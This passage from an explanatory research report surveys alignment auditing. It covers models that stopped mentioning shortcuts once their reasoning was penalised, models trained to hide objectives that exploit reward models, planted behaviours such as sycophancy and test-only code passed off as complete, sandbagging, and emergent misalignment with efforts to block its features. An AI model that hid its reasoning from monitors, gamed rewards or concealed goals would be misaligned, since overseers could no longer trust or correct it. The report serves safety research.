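In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts, although it is only one comparison. Even with the penalty, the model could still gain from taking shortcuts if it did not mention them.

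Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz predicted this, and it also fits Byrnes's condition, because the training directly changed the text used to calculate the penalty. Goodfire's training also changed the model's text, but there the researchers wanted to improve the text itself, and a correction that a good judge considers accurate usually is accurate. In Google's run, the reasoning was evidence of how the model had solved the task, so the model could change its reasoning without changing its behaviour.

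So the two results don't contradict each other. Rewarding a correction because a probe gives it a high score resembles training on the final output with an unusual grader. Penalising a model because a probe detects signs of deception in its activations would be closer to what happened at Google, especially if deception helped the model earn another reward. Goodfire hopes to use its method for other behaviours, including *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users too readily. People often like being agreed with, so a reward based on their approval could conflict with the probe, whereas nothing did in the experiment on false claims.

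### Checking the concept again

Inspecting a concept before training checks it only on the original model's output, which training then changes. Goodfire intended its training to change the output, and the more successful the training is, the less the new responses resemble the ones on which the researchers tested the probes.

An unchanged probe can become less trustworthy as the model improves. Before training, the probe caught about 62% of false claims and wrongly flagged about 2.6% of the others. Suppose a much better model makes only 2 false claims in an answer of 63, and these rates stay the same. The probe would catch an average of 1.2 false claims per answer and flag 1.6 true ones, so most of its flags would be wrong. Since the trained Gemma gives up nearly every claim the probe flags, such a model would lose more true statements than false ones.

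A second inspection should therefore use new answers from the trained model, with new labels, and include plenty of true claims. It should repeat the ranking and calibration tests on both the scoring probes and the probe that flags claims. People should check some of the labels and report how many were wrong. Ideally, some labels would come from a source other than Gemini, because Gemini supplied the training labels and using it again as the grader can't reveal its own mistakes.

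If the old probe stopped working, training a new one on the finished model would also help explain why. If the new probe worked, the information would still be there in a different form, and developers could replace the old probe. If it didn't, the model might have stopped representing the distinction, or might represent it in a way that this kind of probe can't read.

These checks are most useful during training, when there is still time to change the reward. In Goodfire's run, the model had almost stopped maintaining true claims after 60 of the 360 updates. Inspecting a few dozen wrongly flagged claims at that point would have exposed the problem.

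## Auditing language models for hidden objectives and unwanted traits

In most of the earlier studies, reviewers knew which concept they were judging. People who audit a finished language model usually have to work out for themselves whether training gave it an unwanted objective or trait, and if so, what it is. Researchers measure how well auditors do this by planting a trait in a model and not telling the auditors what it is. An audit comes too late to keep a concept out of the training that produced the model, but developers can use its findings to constrain the next training run.

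### Four teams and a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such an experiment, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit the flaws of reward models and to conceal this objective, then asked teams that did not know it to find it. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This is one of the few results in which people found a bad objective that nobody had described to them. But with only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

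*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers planted the same kind of objective in an open copy of the model. They trained the copy on synthetic documents and demonstrations of the behaviour, then trained it not to disclose the objective. The copy has 52 habits that serve the objective, each matching something that reward models supposedly overrate. An auditor who notices one habit, such as recommending bottled water too often, still has to work out the objective behind it.

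People who know the answer can't repeat the experiment, so Anthropic used AI agents as auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data found the objective 13% of the time. Single agents tended to fixate on their first hypotheses. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to success. But the researchers had also used the audited model while developing the agents, which may have inflated the scores. The agents also sometimes failed in ways people wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation.

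### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Results from one model may not apply to others, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The four models for each behaviour differ in whether the researchers planted it with example conversations or with invented documents describing it, and in whether they used a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to admit it.

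The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits for each model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
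| Simulated user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Openings for the model's answers, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

If a developer released every model whose fault the auditor missed, 42% of these faulty models would be released even with the best tool. The figures also overstate the auditor's performance, because a list can count as a success with nine wrong guesses, and somebody would still have to find the right one. Every model in the set has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would report a fault in a sound model.

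Tools that read a model's activations did worse than the three with helper models. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against admissions, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training against admissions, they lowered the success rate by about 3.5 points. SAEs were among the least useful tools and helped little on any type of model.

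An SAE helped in one case. Some models criticised AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 audits of one such model. With an SAE, it succeeded in 8 of 16, because the active features included AI governance and criticism of government, which gave it a subject to ask about. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 without access to the activations when a helper model wrote openings for the audited model's answers.

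### When the evidence does not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without an auditor. They applied each tool to each model and asked a language model whether the output contained enough information to identify the behaviour, according to their accompanying post. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the audits.

In one case, the model's hidden behaviour was to write code that worked only for the test cases and present it as a complete solution. An SAE gave the agent a good clue by producing features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. In another case, summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy. Agents also underused good tools. In two thirds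 of the audits where they could have had the model continue a piece of text, they never did.

Misleading evidence harmed the agent's work. Models pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Nobody has run the benchmark with people, so it's unclear whether human reviewers would handle the same evidence better or worse. But in the Diplomacy study, people also made worse predictions with some of the descriptions that experts had rated highly.

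Another approach is to train an adapter, a small add-on that makes the model describe its own habits. On an earlier version of AuditBench, Shenoy and colleagues' adapter helped the agent find the behaviour in 59% of audits, compared with 53% for the next best tool. When they attached it to the copy of Anthropic's model and asked 100 general questions, the model's answers described 16 of its 52 habits, up from 2 without the adapter. None of the answers stated the objective behind the habits, so a reader would have to infer it from those 16 descriptions.

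Self-descriptions can also be false. Shenoy and colleagues tested two deliberately underperforming models that ten detection methods in an earlier audit had failed to identify reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of the two models' answers mentioned something like underperforming, but so did 15.8% of answers from comparable models without that behaviour, so a single such answer is weak evidence. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that this kind of adapter missed some of their seven planted behaviours entirely and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Their own version, which also uses the model's training data, gave some sign of all seven and roughly halved the rate of false reports.

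All these results depend on how researchers made the test models. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest type of model to 22.2% for the hardest. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that measures of a test model's realism correlate with how easily auditors find its fault, but it does not show that realism is the cause. A tool's score on one set of planted faults is weak evidence of how well it would find a fault that arose by accident.

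### What changes when a model learns bad advice

When developers have a copy of the model from before the suspect training, they can look for what changed. OpenAI researchers did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They were studying *emergent misalignment*, an effect that Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it malicious in general. For example, GPT-4o trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

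Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in four steps:

1. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after the training and used an SAE with 2.1 million features to record how active each feature was.
2. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased and kept the top 1,000.
3. They tested each of these by *steering*, which adds a feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes an answer.
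4. They read the texts that most strongly activated the ten features with the largest effects.

Steering replaces the activations h with

h + αd

where d is the feature's direction and α is the strength. If a feature causes the bad behaviour, a positive α should produce that behaviour in the original model, and a negative α should suppress it in the badly trained one. A strong enough push makes any model write nonsense, so the researchers limited the strength to keep incoherent answers at or below 10%.

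The feature with the strongest effect had the tenth-largest increase in activation. The texts that activated it were mostly quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others in the final ten concerned sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to imitate morally dubious characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthened the imitation because these characters give bad advice. This would explain why the model's behaviour got worse in general, since the characters also do other bad things.

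The size of a feature's change was a poor guide to its importance. None of the nine features that increased more than the toxic persona made the final ten, and six of the ten ranked below 200th by size of increase. The labels would not have helped much either. A reviewer might well have rejected "toxic persona" but would have had little reason to reject "understatement", "first person narrative" or a feature that the researchers could describe only as miscellaneous fiction, even though steering with any of these features made GPT-4o misaligned.

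Steering also showed that the features had different effects. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not make it less accurate about facts. The sarcasm and satire feature did reduce factual accuracy, which someone reading its top examples might not have expected.

The toxic persona feature could also serve as an early warning, letting someone stop training before ordinary tests show a problem. When Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad data, the feature became clearly more active with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero when bad answers made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code.

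They would first have needed to know which feature to watch, and the researchers found it by studying models that were already misaligned. The researchers acknowledge that this audit was fairly easy, because the behaviour was known, a language model could easily recognise it, and the training was short and narrow. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100 when the researchers used only the training data, without prompts chosen to bring out the bad behaviour. But a steering test needs a behaviour to measure, and the researchers don't know how to run one for a fault nobody has identified.

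### Finding causes within one model

In December 2025, OpenAI published a method that doesn't need the earlier copy to choose which features to test. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, compared good and bad answers that one model had given to the same prompt. For each feature, they estimated how much less likely the answer would have been if the feature's activation had been average:

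δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the model's activations on the prompt, ā is their average over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The gradient g measures how small changes in a affect the loss on the answer, which is lower when the answer is more likely.

Suppose the activation along a feature's direction is 3 above average, and the gradient along it is −0.2 for the bad answer and 0.1 for the good one. Then δ is 0.6 for the bad answer and −0.3 for the good one, and the difference of 0.9 suggests that the feature favoured the bad answer. The researchers averaged these differences over 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on bad health advice, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

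The estimate assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant between the actual activation and the average, which may not be true, so the researchers checked the top 100 features by steering. They compared these with the 100 features whose activation differed most between the faulty model and a sound one. For both faults, more of the features chosen by the estimate changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

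The same feature came first for both misalignment and undesirable agreement. Steering towards it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable agreement by 40%. A language model that read the feature's top examples described them as long political arguments about policy, government and ideology. It described the answers produced by steering as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". The researchers named the feature "provocative", which fits both descriptions. A reviewer who saw only the top examples would probably have labelled it "politics" and seen no connection with bad health advice.

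### Features that training weakens

Wang and colleagues concentrated on features that became more active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, also from December 2025, examined the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. Many of those with the strongest effects concerned answering questions and giving advice. Restoring the feature whose activation fell most reduced misaligned and incoherent answers to below 1% each in all the misaligned models. Web pages with instructions and explanations activated this feature most. In chats, it was most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the researchers called it the "assistant persona" feature.

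Suppressing these features in the original model often did little to make it misaligned. OpenAI therefore describes them as protecting against misalignment, whereas the toxic persona actively drives it. A reviewer who checks only for bad concepts entering a model would miss the loss of these features, because nobody would think to reject "explanatory content", so the reviewer also needs a list of the concepts that training is taking away.

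### Blocking features during training

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used this kind of audit to choose which features to constrain during fine-tuning. They identified features that cause emergent misalignment and then penalised changes in them. The main experiments used the small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B and a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features at layer 20 of 32.

To find the features, the researchers first trained a copy of the model on bad financial advice, which made it misaligned. They then selected features in three stages:

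1. They compared the copy with the original on 44 prompts and kept the 250 features that had increased most and the 250 that had decreased most.
2. They steered with each feature at a fixed strength, to see whether it could cause misalignment in the original and reduce it in the copy. They kept up to 40 features from each group.
3. They varied the strength for each remaining feature, allowing at most 10% incoherent answers. For the main experiments, they dropped any feature that could not both cause and reduce misalignment, and kept the 20 that reduced it most.

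A language model judged the answers throughout, and no stage required a person to read what a feature represented. Features that only protect against misalignment, as many of OpenAI's assistant features seem to, could fail the third stage's requirement.

The researchers then started again from the original model and added a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of [Σ max(0, z − z₀)² + Σ max(0, z₀ − z)²]

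Here z is a feature's activation in the model being trained, and z₀ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. The first sum covers features that rise with misalignment, and the second covers those that fall. If a feature of the first kind goes from 0.5 to 0.8, it adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the sum at that token, but if it drops to 0.3, it adds nothing. The setting λ controls the penalty's weight.

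After ordinary training on bad financial advice, 40% of the model's answers to a separate set of prompts were misaligned. That share fell to 21% with λ at 1,000 and to 2.8% with λ at 100,000, but at the higher setting 12% of answers were incoherent. The same 20 features also worked in other fields, such as law and health. On average across six of these fields, with λ at 13,000, misalignment fell by 93%, incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by about 4%.

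The training task was to give bad advice, so a model did well if it answered law or health questions wrongly but stayed harmless on other topics. This makes the test harder than most real uses, where developers want good answers on every topic.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared their method with four others: asking for the bad behaviour explicitly in the training prompts, steering during training, steering after training, and penalising any departure from the original model's outputs. Their method reduced misalignment more than the others did at the same task performance. Blocking 20 random features had no effect, and blocking the 20 features that had changed most helped only partly, so the steering tests were worth doing. Penalising only increases or only decreases worked less well than penalising both, which fits OpenAI's finding that misalignment involves both.

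A version with 42 features did better still, although the paper gives inconsistent figures for it, with reductions in misalignment between 95% and 98%.

### When the misalignment returned

These results come from a single pass through the training data. When training continued, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. After two passes with λ at 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the blocked features had not become active again. A developer who monitored only those features would have concluded that the gate was still working.

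The researchers tested several explanations for the misalignment's return. Freezing all the layers after layer 20 did not prevent it, so changes in those layers were not necessary. When they replaced the activations at layer 20 with the original model's as the model wrote each token, the misalignment disappeared. The cause was therefore present at that layer, in something other than the 20 blocked features. They searched again and found other features there that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment, with a little over half the average effect of the first set. Blocking both sets kept misalignment lower but did not eliminate it.

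Something similar happened with the bird classifiers, where retraining replaced "beach" with "water". In both cases, people blocked one concept, but the training data still rewarded what it had been used for. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment, the training data was still all bad advice. Correcting the data, where possible, may be more reliable than blocking a concept. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned by learning to write insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment to 0.1%.

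### Causal tests and human reading

A steering test catches errors that don't show up in a list of a feature's top examples. A feature can have an accurate label and still do something the label doesn't suggest, as "understatement" did. A feature can also become much more active without causing the behaviour that worries people.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether tools that read activations could reveal the causes of a model's behaviour without any intervention. They collected thousands of odd behaviours that nobody had planted in the models. In one, the model Gemma gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30, so the original names had caused the mistake. An AI agent then had to predict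 whether such edits would change the behaviour. Agents with SAE features or either of two tools that describe activations in words did no better than agents that only read the conversation.

The descriptions usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. For one of the tools, a language model found an explicit causal statement in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit had changed the behaviour. These tools had all helped in earlier audits of models with planted faults, so success in such audits may not carry over to naturally arising faults. In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive until somebody has tested them by changing the prompt or the activations.

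They tested only predictions of simple behaviours whose causes anyone with access to the model could check directly. Reading activations may still help people think of a hypothesis, as it did when an SAE pointed the auditor towards AI regulation. A causal test can't replace that step, because it measures only the behaviour somebody has chosen to measure. The 44 prompts in the OpenAI and BLOCK-EM experiments covered known kinds of misconduct, so a feature that caused some other harm could have passed every test.

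Steering can push a feature well beyond its usual activation and produce behaviour that the feature would never cause in normal use. It also adds the same direction at every token, whereas a real feature may be active only in certain passages. Testing in both directions helps, because suppressing a feature in the faulty model shows whether the fault depends on it at its natural strength. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses the same two-way test on other open models. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also compared their results with those from steering with random features, a control that every such test should include.

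Even a perfect causal test would leave people to decide whether to block a feature that also has good uses. The feature for sarcasm in fiction contributes to emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but a novelist may want sarcasm. The "provocative" feature responds to political argument, and a model that lost it might write worse speeches. Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured incoherence, refusals and performance on the training task, which wouldn't reveal this kind of loss. To learn what else a feature does, a reviewer would need to read its ordinary examples as well as its strongest ones, and compare the model's fiction and speeches with and without the block.
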